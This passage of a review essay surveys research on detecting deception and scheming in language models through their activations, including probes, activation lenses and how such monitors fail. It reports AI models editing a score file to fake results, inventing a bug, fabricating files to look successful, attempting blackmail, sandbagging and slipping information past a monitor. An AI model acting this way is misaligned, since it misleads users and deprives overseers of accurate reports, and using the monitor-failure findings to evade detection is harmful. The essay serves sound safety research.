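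In another case, the model's behavior matched the lens output. Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score, but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Neither word was in the nearby text. This is good evidence that the lens can reveal a model's unspoken assessment of its own action, but it comes from a single transcript. Gurnee and colleagues don't report how often "manipulation" appears when a model edits a file honestly.

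The researchers ran a more systematic comparison on a model that another group had trained in a way that led it to write malicious code. The model first learned from documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then began to cheat during reinforcement learning on such tasks. Later safety training improved its behavior in chat but not in longer coding jobs. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a function that checks credit card numbers, and read the lens at the start of each reply. Words such as "secretly", "trick", "fraud" and "fake" appeared often, but were almost entirely absent in a comparison model without this training.

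The words were already common after the model had learned from the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect the documents' subject matter rather than an intention to sabotage the code at hand. A developer could still treat them as a reason to investigate a newly trained model, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular reply is deceptive.

### Does all difficult reasoning go through it?

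The lens can detect only concepts that are single tokens, which is why "blackmail" appeared as "black". Gurnee and colleagues also built a version for about 12,700 common words, using activations from passages written so that each word would naturally come next. It recovered "blackmail" in full, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes produced the final answer instead of an intermediate step. Both methods might miss a plan that has no short name.

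A list of words also leaves out how the words relate to one another. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one, the lens gave "fake". It also gave "fake", along with "fraud", when Opus 4.5 read search results that someone had fabricated to mislead it. From the words alone, an operator could not tell whether the model was deceiving someone or had noticed an attempt to deceive it.

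Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, raise a more general objection in the invited commentary. They accept that models have a privileged set of representations that they can report and reason with, but doubt that the evidence yet shows that this reasoning all passes through a single stream. The lens selects patterns because they affect later output, so it may tend to find patterns with a wide influence even if they work through unrelated mechanisms. An operator could use a privileged set to decide where to look first, but could count on difficult reasoning appearing there only if it had to pass through a single stream.

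In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with the human brain. A theory they helped develop inspired the research. In that theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace of limited capacity that broadcasts it to many specialized systems. They call the result a landmark, but in their first draft they objected that nobody had shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry they expect of such a workspace. They also wrote that a capacity of 25 concepts seemed large next to the three or four that people can hold in working memory, and that a transformer lacks the loops that keep activity going in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues then added the experiments with blended countries and word lists, which partly answer the objections about entry and capacity.

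Limited capacity in the J-space would help a monitor, whether or not the J-space resembles human consciousness, because a complicated plan would have to compete for space with everything else. Gurnee and colleagues found some competition when they asked a model to copy a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. At tokens where either the citrus fruits or the arithmetic appeared in the reading, the other appeared 9% of the time, compared with 29% when the researchers combined readings from separate prompts. The answer to the arithmetic still appeared in the reading at some point during the copying in 72% of trials, down from 95% when arithmetic was the only extra task. A model can therefore fit a short calculation into a few tokens of unrelated text, and a monitor that averaged over the sentence might miss it.

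Nanda has independently reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, so they are probably not specific to Claude. On some of his prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so those prompts did not confirm that the model had used the step first. He finds the evidence for a kind of working memory compelling and expects the lens to help auditors come up with hypotheses. He also expects it to miss important things and produce many false alarms, as he says basically all existing interpretability techniques do.

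### When the reasoning has to go on the page

The argument also applies to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because a single pass has a fixed number of layers. In the sum that Opus 4.5 solved, about eight layers on the 100-point scale separated 21 from 42. At that rate, there is room for six or seven sequential steps between layers 38 and 92. The true limit will vary, since models can combine steps or do some of them in parallel.

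Adding more tokens does not remove the limit on how much reasoning a model can do in one pass, because the lower layers at a later token can use a result only if the model has written it in the text. Written reasoning therefore acts as external memory. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this gives a monitor an opportunity, because a model must write intermediate text to complete a task that is too long for one pass.

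Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of the same exchange between internal and external memory. Removing the most active contents of the J-space hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The written steps had apparently taken over some of the J-space's work.

A model that has to write out its reasoning may still produce text that a reader can't understand. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, so a long calculation needs many tokens, but the argument doesn't require them to have their usual meanings. The model can also leave out anything that later steps don't need. It might have to record the figures for a fraudulent set of accounts, but not the fact that they are fraudulent.

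Written reasoning can also fail to determine the final answer. In one geometry problem, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out the correct answer, 24, but kept writing 48. It noticed the mistake and wrote that the answer was 24, but still gave 48 as its final answer. A monitor that read only the written reasoning would have predicted 24.

The argument from necessity still holds for tasks that exceed what a model can do in one pass, but it covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. It has never covered simple lies, such as a false sentence about a mailbox, which take hardly any computation. Tests of written reasoning can also be hard to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote that the blackmail scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail only after researchers had suppressed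 its recognition that it was being tested. A model's written reasoning might contain no plan to deceive because the model had not formed one during the test.

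## Do models store a plan or work it out again?

A model whose written reasoning contains no plan may have settled on one earlier, or may work it out again each time it matters. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this question about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. A schemer has to do reasoning that an honest model can skip. It must infer from its long-term goal that it should do well in training, and it must check whether the time has come to stop pretending. Carlsmith suggests that a model could store the first conclusion or derive it again whenever it needs it. The model may need to repeat the check, because the answer depends on who is watching at the time.

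Carlsmith argues that training may select against schemers because this reasoning uses computation. If a network can do at most 10,000 sequential steps per pass, and deciding to do well in training takes ten of them, a model that decides afresh on every pass would give up about 0.1% of its computation. Its goal could be simpler, but Carlsmith estimates that this would save at most 0.0001% of a large model's weights. He concludes that the lost computation probably outweighs the saved weights, though both may be too small to affect training.

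A probe would give different results in each case. If training fixed the conclusion in the weights, the model would do well out of habit, and a probe for strategic reasoning would find none. Carlsmith adds that training might then remove the goal that led to the conclusion. If the model reached the conclusion during a conversation and stored it in its activations, the reasoning would appear once, and later tokens would use only the stored result. If the model derived the conclusion repeatedly, a burst of reasoning would appear each time.

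Repetition could help a monitor. If a model repeats a derivation 50 times and a probe has a 5% chance of catching it each time, the chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This assumes the chances are independent, which is optimistic, since a probe that misses a derivation once will probably miss it again in the same form.

What agents write doesn't show whether they stored a plan or worked it out again. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, found that some agents schemed in their actions with no sign of it in their written reasoning, at nontrivial rates in every setup. They may have been acting on a conclusion they had already stored, or reaching it again without writing it down. Experiments on models' internals provide more direct evidence, but nearly all of them used harmless tasks.

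### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known case of a stored plan is a rhyme. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". They studied the model with a transcoder, a separate network that represents a model's activity as a small number of active features, many of which stand for something recognizable. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

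*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem. They tried this at each position in the prompt, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

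This is a stored state in the full sense. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed those features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

Jacopin looked for the same mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. Adding a word's feature at the line break had a strong but brief effect. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 attempts, and the rhyme did not change. A typical result with "around" as the added word was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "out" keeps the poem's own rhyme.

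A search through features can miss a plan that the features don't capture, so Jacopin also ran a test without them. The test used pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word, which set a different rhyme. Jacopin copied all the activations at the line break from one poem into the other and let Gemma write the fourth line. Gemma used the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 attempts, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

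The activations at the line break did differ between the paired poems, so they contained information about the rhyme that had little or no effect on the line's ending. A probe could have read that information and made it look as if the model had a plan. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than these models and only one of them rhymed well enough for the swapping test.

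### Keeping the sound and choosing the word later

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) traces how Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters rhyme the second line of a couplet with the first. The models begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark its approaching end direct attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme's sound are active. Attention copies these sound features forward, and they raise the scores of words that rhyme.

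The model has therefore stored the sound but not the word. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the sound at the end of the first line with one from another couplet, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhymes without the replacement. But the wording before the new rhyme did not make it more likely. With the replacement still in place, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original wording as after the wording it had written with the new sound.

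Hanna and Ameisen call it forward planning when an internal state causes a particular later word, and backward planning when the state also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. They found backward planning over very short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a 14-billion-parameter model had active features for "accountant", which led it to write "an" instead of "a". Removing those features made it worse at choosing "an". Models with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer always wrote "a".

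In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition of forward planning, under which a model only has to represent properties of a later word at an earlier position. A stored rhyme sound would qualify. They report implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about the rhyme becomes readable at the line break as models grow, in all three families it tested. But every Qwen3 model up to 32 billion parameters and every Llama-3 model up to 70 billion still relied on the last word of the first line. Size alone may therefore not explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku used the line break.

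A lie could come about the same way as these rhymes. An agent might store "the deletion failed" where it read the error message and "the user wants this finished" where it read the request, and combine them only when it writes the report. A probe could read both facts early on, but it could read them just as easily in an agent that was about to tell the truth.

### Looking up a belief when someone asks

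Strategic deception depends on what another person believes, so a deceptive model has to keep track of beliefs somehow. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks characters' beliefs in short stories. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The researchers then asked the model what Bob or Carla believed a container held.

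Prakash and colleagues found that the model does most of this work after it has read the question. While reading the story, it labels each character, container and drink as first or second. It stores the labels of each drink's character and container at that drink's token. When the question names Carla and her container, the last token of the prompt receives copies of their labels. Attention matches these with the labels stored at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's own label, "second". Another round of attention uses that label to find the drink and retrieve the word itself. They call each retrieval a lookback.

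To test this account, the researchers ran the model on another story in which the characters and containers appeared in the opposite order and the drinks were different. The right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activation at the last token of that prompt into the run on the original story, where the right answer was "coffee". When they copied it from a layer above 56, the answer became "tea", so the activation already held the drink. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either question. In those layers the activation meant "the first drink", and the model looked up what that was in the story it was reading. The researchers found the same pattern across 80 pairs of stories.

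A probe trained to detect "coffee" at the last token would therefore fail in layers 34 to 52, although the activation there determines the answer. A probe for "second" should succeed, but only someone who had read the story would know what its output referred to. Similarly, an activation that encoded "repeat the claim from the earlier report" could lead to a lie without encoding what the claim is or that it is false.

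Lookbacks combine storage with recomputation. The model stores facts along with labels, and works out the belief when a question requires it. Prakash and colleagues point out that this suits a model that reads the facts before the question, since labelling a fact takes less work than answering every possible question about it in advance. By the same reasoning, a model that has just read an error message has little need to work out what it will tell the user until it starts writing the report. The experiments don't rule out that the model also worked out the belief earlier and stored a copy that its answer did not use.

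### Following a series of changes

An agent that keeps up a false account has to remember what it has claimed, and each new claim changes what it can say next. The natural way to track these changes is to store the current situation and update it. Transformers are badly suited to this because each update would have to happen in a higher layer than the last. A model with 32 layers would run out of layers after about 32 updates, unless it wrote the results out as text.

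Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. They found that the models combined the moves in blocks, and found no evidence that they updated the arrangement one move at a time. At the eighth move, for example, the first step combines moves 7 and 8. The second adds moves 5 and 6, which the model has already combined at the token for move 6. The third adds moves 1 to 4, already combined at the token for move 4. Each step doubles the length of the block, so ten steps are enough for 1,024 moves. Some models also computed early whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements.

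So the model works out the arrangement again at each token instead of updating the previous one, but it reuses partial results from earlier tokens. A probe on a fixed layer could easily lead an operator to think the model had lost track of the arrangement. If each step takes one layer, then at the fourth move the second layer holds the complete arrangement. At the eighth move the same layer holds only the combined effect of the last four moves, so a probe for the current arrangement would fail there, although the model goes on to get it right.

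The experiment shows how transformers can follow changes, but it doesn't show that they handle cover stories this way. These models had been trained on this one task, and an agent's earlier claims are usually in the text, where the agent can look them up.

### Preparing for later words, or leaving useful traces

At a later token, a model may use information from an earlier token that it did not compute for that purpose. For example, it may represent the sound of "grab it" simply because it has just read those words, and then use that representation to find a rhyme. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu et al., 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token that does not help it predict the next word but will help with later ones. On the breadcrumbs hypothesis, it computes only what helps with the next word, and some of this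 happens to be useful later.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" compares ordinary models with "myopic" ones, which were trained so that the computation at each token was not adjusted to help predict later words. If pre-caching matters, meaning that models compute information early because later words will need it, the myopic models should do worse. Ordinary transformers did learn to pre-cache on an artificial task designed to reward preparation. On natural language, the results better fit the "breadcrumbs" explanation, in which the computation that helps predict the next word also happens to help with later ones. This was especially true in small models, and pre-caching became more important as models grew.

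Pre-caching and breadcrumbs both leave a stored state, but only pre-caching resembles an intention. A breadcrumb at an error message would mostly contain information about the error. A probe that fired there might predict a false report because errors often precede false reports, even if the model had not yet planned one.

Training methods may also affect how much models prepare. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary pretraining, a model always continues from the correct text, even if it would have chosen the wrong word. It never has to continue from mistakes caused by its own poor preparation. In reinforcement learning, it continues from its own output, so poor planning hurts its performance more. Developers train agents this way, so agents may store more plans than experiments on rhyming couplets suggest.

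### An agent on its way to a false report

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this question on deception itself. The researchers gave an agent based on Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete as asked, for example because a tool was broken or a file it needed did not exist. They did not tell it to deceive. In some runs it reported the problem, and in others it guessed, substituted another source or made up a file to look successful. The researchers collected 1,500 runs for training and 500 for testing, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive runs in each set.

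In each run they identified the decisive step, the first one in which the agent's behavior showed how the run would turn out. They used only activations from before that step. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens the agent wrote in each step, then averaged the results over steps:

g = average over steps (average over tokens of h)

Their detector compares these averages, for all layers together, with those of the honest and deceptive training runs. It measures similarity with a neural network trained to separate the two groups. A run's score is its distance from the honest group minus its distance from the deceptive group.

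The detector reached an AUROC of 0.894 when given every step before the decisive one. A detector trained and tested on runs with the last seven of those steps removed reached 0.904. Detectors trained on one amount of shortening usually stayed above 0.8 when tested on others. However, the 0.894 and 0.904 may come from different sets of runs, because only runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one have any left after seven are removed.

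Li and colleagues also applied the same detectors to the first step of each run, then to the first two steps, and so on. The average AUROC rose from 0.512 after one step to 0.800 after ten. They conclude that information about the coming deception becomes easier to recover as a run goes on. The low starting figure does not rule out such information in the first step, because they had not trained any detector on first steps alone.

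Finally, they tried to make the agent honest, intervening only in runs that the detector had flagged. They subtracted the average deceptive activation from the average honest one and added twice this difference at every layer while the agent was writing. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 (56.0%) became honest and 7 became invalid. Across the whole test set, the share of honest runs rose from 50.0% to 71.6%.

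Steering also made some runs less honest. Of the 48 flagged runs that would have been honest without it, only 35 stayed honest. After steering, 56% of the runs that would have been deceptive and 73% of those that would have been honest ended honestly. The results would look fairly similar if steering had largely disrupted the agent and given each run a new outcome, with about a 60% chance of honesty. Steering by the same amount in random directions would help distinguish such disruption from a specific effect on honesty, but Li and colleagues don't report doing so.

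### Why this does not reveal a stored intention

These results show that something in the agent's activations predicts a false report several steps ahead. The agent may form an intention early and keep it, but the same results would be likely if it kept no intention and reached the same decision again at each step.

Averaging activations over a run is enough to hide whether the agent stored an intention to deceive or derived it again at each step. Suppose a run has ten steps. If the agent forms the intention in one step, adding 10 to the activation along some direction, and later steps read it from there, the average is 1. If the agent instead derives a weaker version in every step, adding 1 each time, the average is also 1, so the detector receives the same number.

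The detector is also nonlinear, so it can combine facts that the agent has not combined. One part of the activations might indicate that a tool has failed, and another that the agent has several plausible files available. If runs with both features usually end in deception, the detector can learn this even though the agent has not yet combined the two facts.

The labels don't help, because they record how each run ended. Li and colleagues describe the signals as predictors of behavior rather than direct evidence of deceptive intent. For example, an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool may be more likely to eventually invent a result. If so, its activations during the retries would predict deception even if it still meant to do the task properly at that point.

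Most importantly, the text alone may be enough to predict the outcome. By the tenth step, it includes everything the agent has tried and how each attempt went, so a person reading it might also guess which runs would end in a false report. The paper has no text-only baseline, such as a classifier that reads the same steps without the activations, so we can't tell how much the activations add. Zhang and colleagues' probe did very well on Gemini's reports using only the text, which is a reason for caution.

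Predictions of a model's later output from its activations would probably improve over a run even if the model had no growing intention. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how well two models' activations predicted the tokens each model would write later in a random generation task. The predictions were much worse for more distant tokens, but improved as the model's own output accumulated. By the end of the run, they explained nearly 80% of the variance in future tokens for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. The paper describes this partly as planning and partly as convergence, in which the model's earlier output narrows down what it will do next.

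The steering also can't show whether the agent was reading its intention from an earlier step or deriving it again. Li and colleagues left the earlier activations unchanged and altered those at the newest token throughout the rest of the run, which could override the intention in either case. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter would have to erase the signal only at an early step.

### When the transcript is not enough

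In all these experiments, the text and the weights determine the activations, as the comparison of runs with and without a cache showed. An investigator can therefore recompute the activations later from the full transcript, but not from only part of it.

Some systems save memory by keeping cached results only for the most recent tokens. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) tests what survives in such a cache. They gave five models a secret code followed by filler, kept only the last 512 positions in a rolling cache, and asked for the code, scoring four possible answers. When the code was just outside the last 512 tokens and they recomputed everything from those tokens, accuracy averaged 24.4%, about chance. With the rolling cache, Mistral 7B was still 97% accurate just after the code's own entry was dropped, and Meta's Muse Glimmer was 100% accurate. The smallest model,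 Qwen2.5-0.5B, was only 32% accurate. Information about the code had passed into later tokens' cached results while the code was still available, and it remained there after the code's entry was gone.

A dishonest plan could persist in the same way after the text that prompted it is gone. Someone who recomputed the activations from the visible text would miss a state that the running model was still using. The complete transcript would be enough to recover that state if the investigator processed it in the same order and dropped the same entries. This is also true of recurrent models such as Mamba, which replace the growing cache with a fixed-size state that they update at each token. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H combines such layers with a few ordinary attention layers.

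Even a complete transcript is not enough to recover the activations of a model that reasons without producing text. Instead of choosing a token, such a model can feed the vector from its last layer back in as the next input. After several hidden steps it writes a word, and the transcript shows only the word. Running the transcript through the model again would skip the hidden steps and produce different activations. An investigator would have to repeat those steps exactly, which is impossible if they involved random choices that nobody recorded. Using another model in place of the original, as was done for Gemini, would not work either.

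Feeding the last layer's result back to the first also removes the limit that prevents ordinary transformers from tracking a situation as it changes move by move. The model could reach a conclusion once, keep it in the vector it passes along, and build on it for any number of steps without writing anything. Carlsmith noted that his estimate of the extra computation scheming requires might not apply to models with more recurrent processing, or with a memory that lets them avoid deciding again on every pass. In such a model, a plan could be a lasting state that a probe can read at every step, but someone would have to read or save that state while the model was running.

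## Do different kinds of deception share an internal state?

A probe that detects a plan in one agent may miss it in another if the agents deceive people differently. Developers can't collect examples of every kind of deception, so they have to hope that the kinds they train on share an internal state with the kinds they don't. Researchers check this with transfer tests, training a probe on one kind of deception and applying it to another, and many probes have failed.

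A probe trained on one kind of deception may fail to detect another for any of three reasons. The two kinds may have no internal state in common, in which case developers would need a separate probe for each. They may share a state that the probe missed because its training examples let it rely on something else, and developers would then need better examples. Or the replies that researchers labelled deceptive may not have been strategic deception, in which case a good detector should have ignored them and developers would need better tests.

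### From new topics to new kinds of lie

Detecting lies is a very easy test for a probe when only their topic changes. *Rift* (2026) trained probes for a small Qwen model on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on lies about others, such as science. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six combinations. But every lie followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have detected the template.

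Natarajan and colleagues used more varied deceptions. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, varying the instructions, the facts that followed them, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the statement is about. However, the honest and deceptive training examples differ only in their instructions, so the choice of instructions should matter a great deal even if a probe detects something incidental about their wording.

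A probe trained with the generic instruction to be deceptive had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test sets. Choosing the best probe for each test set, from a group aimed at 16 types of deception, raised the average by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for a universal probe. Choosing probes after seeing the results would raise the average even if they differed only by luck, so Natarajan and colleagues also split each test set in half. The same probe did best on both halves 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so some probes do suit some deceptions better than others.

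The names of the types of deception are only a rough guide to which probe will work. Natarajan and colleagues created an artificial test set for each type, and the probe designed for that type ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies had correlations of at least 0.84 with each other, while the probe for counterfeiting resembled none of the others. This looks more like a few shared states than one state for all deception or a separate state for each type.

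Probes sometimes do worse than chance. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a benchmark that varies what a model lies about and why it lies. In one of its tests, the model is asked whether it knows how to do something hazardous, and a denial counts as a lie if the model has already shown that it knows. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this test, so it usually ranked honest admissions as more deceptive than false denials.

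In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same reversal in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one, and more flexible probes did little better. But a probe trained on half of the test examples scored about 0.95 on the other half. The activations therefore distinguished lies from honest answers, but the first probe scored them the wrong way round. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that models represent a plain fabrication in the opposite way to a denial made under safety pressure. A simpler possibility is that the probe partly detects behavior that safety training discourages, such as lying or admitting to hazardous knowledge.

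Training on several kinds of lie at once did not solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, separately and together, and the mixture was never the best on any test, but they used only 1,000 examples. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models, rather than probes, to say whether a reply was a lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training set, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to read pictures made of text characters did transfer to deliberately bad chess moves, which also involve pretending to lack an ability. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognized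 this kind of pretence.

### A shared signal that the probe missed

A failed transfer test shows only that one set of probe weights does not work on the new cases. Another set might work. Yoo and Skapars limited a role-play probe to a few well-chosen directions, which improved its performance on sandbagging and raised its AUROC on insider-trading reports from 0.706 to 0.929. The limited probe nearly matched probes trained directly on those tests.

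Their search may exaggerate how much the kinds of deception share. The probe's weights came from role-play examples, but the search used labelled examples from the new test to choose which directions the probe could use. Suppose a direction carries information about sandbagging but none about role-play. Its weight will be small, and its sign will be a matter of chance. The search will keep the direction if the sign is right and discard it otherwise, so a set of such directions could perform well even if role-play and sandbagging share no internal state.

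Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that avoids this problem. Without using any examples from the new tests, they had a language model read the role-play replies that scored highest and lowest on each direction and judge which directions would likely matter in other settings. The probe reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging, up from 0.606. This is good evidence that role-play shares an internal state with insider trading, but weak evidence that it shares one with sandbagging.

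von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified one thing that earlier probes had learned by mistake. They asked a model a question such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared the probe's scores for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tested had an AUROC below 0.4. These probes mostly treated disobedience as dishonesty, probably because honest replies in their training examples were also the ones that did what the model was supposed to do. The exception often gave reversed results on other tests.

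To separate truth from obedience, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on true and false statements about cities, translations and chemical elements. They included cases where the model was instructed to give the wrong answer, so that obedience no longer predicted the label across the whole training set. They then tested the probe on 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Both a true and a false answer followed the same description of each character, so the probe could not use the description to tell them apart. The new probe scored 0.976. The paired-instruction probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.438, although it had scored 0.862 when only the false answers followed a description of a character.

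This is strong evidence that a probe can fail even when the signal is readable. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, a probe that read the answer to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the test with square brackets and two similar tests, but only 0.171 on the characters.

Writing style can mislead a probe too. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean examples, but their scores collapsed when the style changed. Probes trained on several styles scored about 0.98 on styles left out of training. Kumar then compared four accounts of the signal. It might lie along a single direction, in a subspace (any mixture of a few directions), or in a cone (mixtures that use only positive amounts of each direction). It might also be a by-product of entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about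 the next token.

Removing whatever entropy could predict changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so entropy does not explain the result. A probe limited to one dimension scored only 0.61 to 0.80. No subspace passed a significance test, but probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. Kumar concludes that many features carry the signal together, each too weak to stand out alone, which is also compatible with a cone. A distributed code like this need not prevent detection, but many choices of probe weights can work on the training examples and fail elsewhere.

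A single probe can also detect several kinds of deception that share no internal state. Suppose that flattering a user adds 2 to the activation along one direction, u, and that denying an ability adds 2 along a perpendicular direction, v. A probe with weights u gives denials the same average score as honest replies, but a probe with weights u + v scores both kinds of lie 2 higher on average than honest replies. It would still miss a third kind of lie along a direction perpendicular to both. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred only selectively to some honesty tests, whereas a probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. The paper infers that general truth directions exist. They do in the sense that matters to an operator, because a single probe works, but the kinds of deception may still not share a state. Only a test on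 a kind that was absent from training can show that they share one.

Luikham (2026) measured the overlap more directly in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. Luikham either instructed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to deceive or gave it a scenario with only an incentive to do so. For each case, Luikham subtracted the average honest activation from the average deceptive one, then calculated the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine was 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, compared with 0.011 for random directions. Squaring 0.519 gives the share of one direction that lies along the other, about 27%.

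That overlap was enough for probes trained on one kind of deception to detect the other fairly well. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, and the best score for a probe trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 0.918. But a classifier trained on instructed cases to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest replies did much worse, recognizing only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The overlap also appeared mainly while the model was writing. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were close to zero, and a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception scored only 0.604. In these scenarios, there was little sign of a decision to deceive that a probe could read before the reply began.

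### Which of the test cases were strategic deception?

All these figures depend on labels, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They adapt a scale from animal research. A stick insect deceives passively, because its body looks like a twig whatever it does. Conditioned deception is a response to a cue, like an opossum playing dead. Tactical deception depends on what the deceiver expects someone else to believe, as when a poker player bluffs but would play differently against another opponent. Strategic deception by an AI belongs at this level.

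Behavior alone often doesn't show whether a model planned to deceive or acted out of habit. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. The training rewarded decisions that favored certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to get information about nationality past the monitor, or it may have learned to write critically about some people without representing why. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but say a separate investigation would be needed to find out.

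Another doubt is that some apparent lies may be role-play. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs, the model is a secret service agent whose facility has had a breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention. An author who writes such a scene isn't trying to deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. But their question may have been what first raised the issue of realism, so the guess doesn't prove that Gemini was treating the scene as fiction when it answered the president.

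A probe might transfer between two role-play tests because it detects a fictional speaker. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites an argument by Joshi and colleagues that models learn during pretraining to group truthful and untruthful personas. Replies from two untruthful characters could then share a state that represents the type of character, even if the model does not intend to mislead its actual user.

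A prompt may also change what a model believes, so that a false statement is sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. But when a model was playing a MASK character, telling it that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it state its real identity. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, a lie detector should not flag Gemini's claim to be Qwen.

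Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model may not know why it gave an answer. In one of their settings, a star marked the correct answer in several example questions. The model then chose a wrong answer marked with a star and gave a plausible explanation that never mentioned the star. This counted as a lie about its reasoning. But if the part of the computation that wrote the explanation had no access to the star's effect, the model invented a reason without concealing anything, so a detector would have no concealment to find.

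Wrong labels can make a good detector look poor. Suppose that a detector recognizes strategic deception perfectly, but only 40% of the replies labelled deceptive are strategic, and the other 60% look like honest replies to the detector. It ranks the strategic ones above every honest reply and does no better than chance on the rest:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

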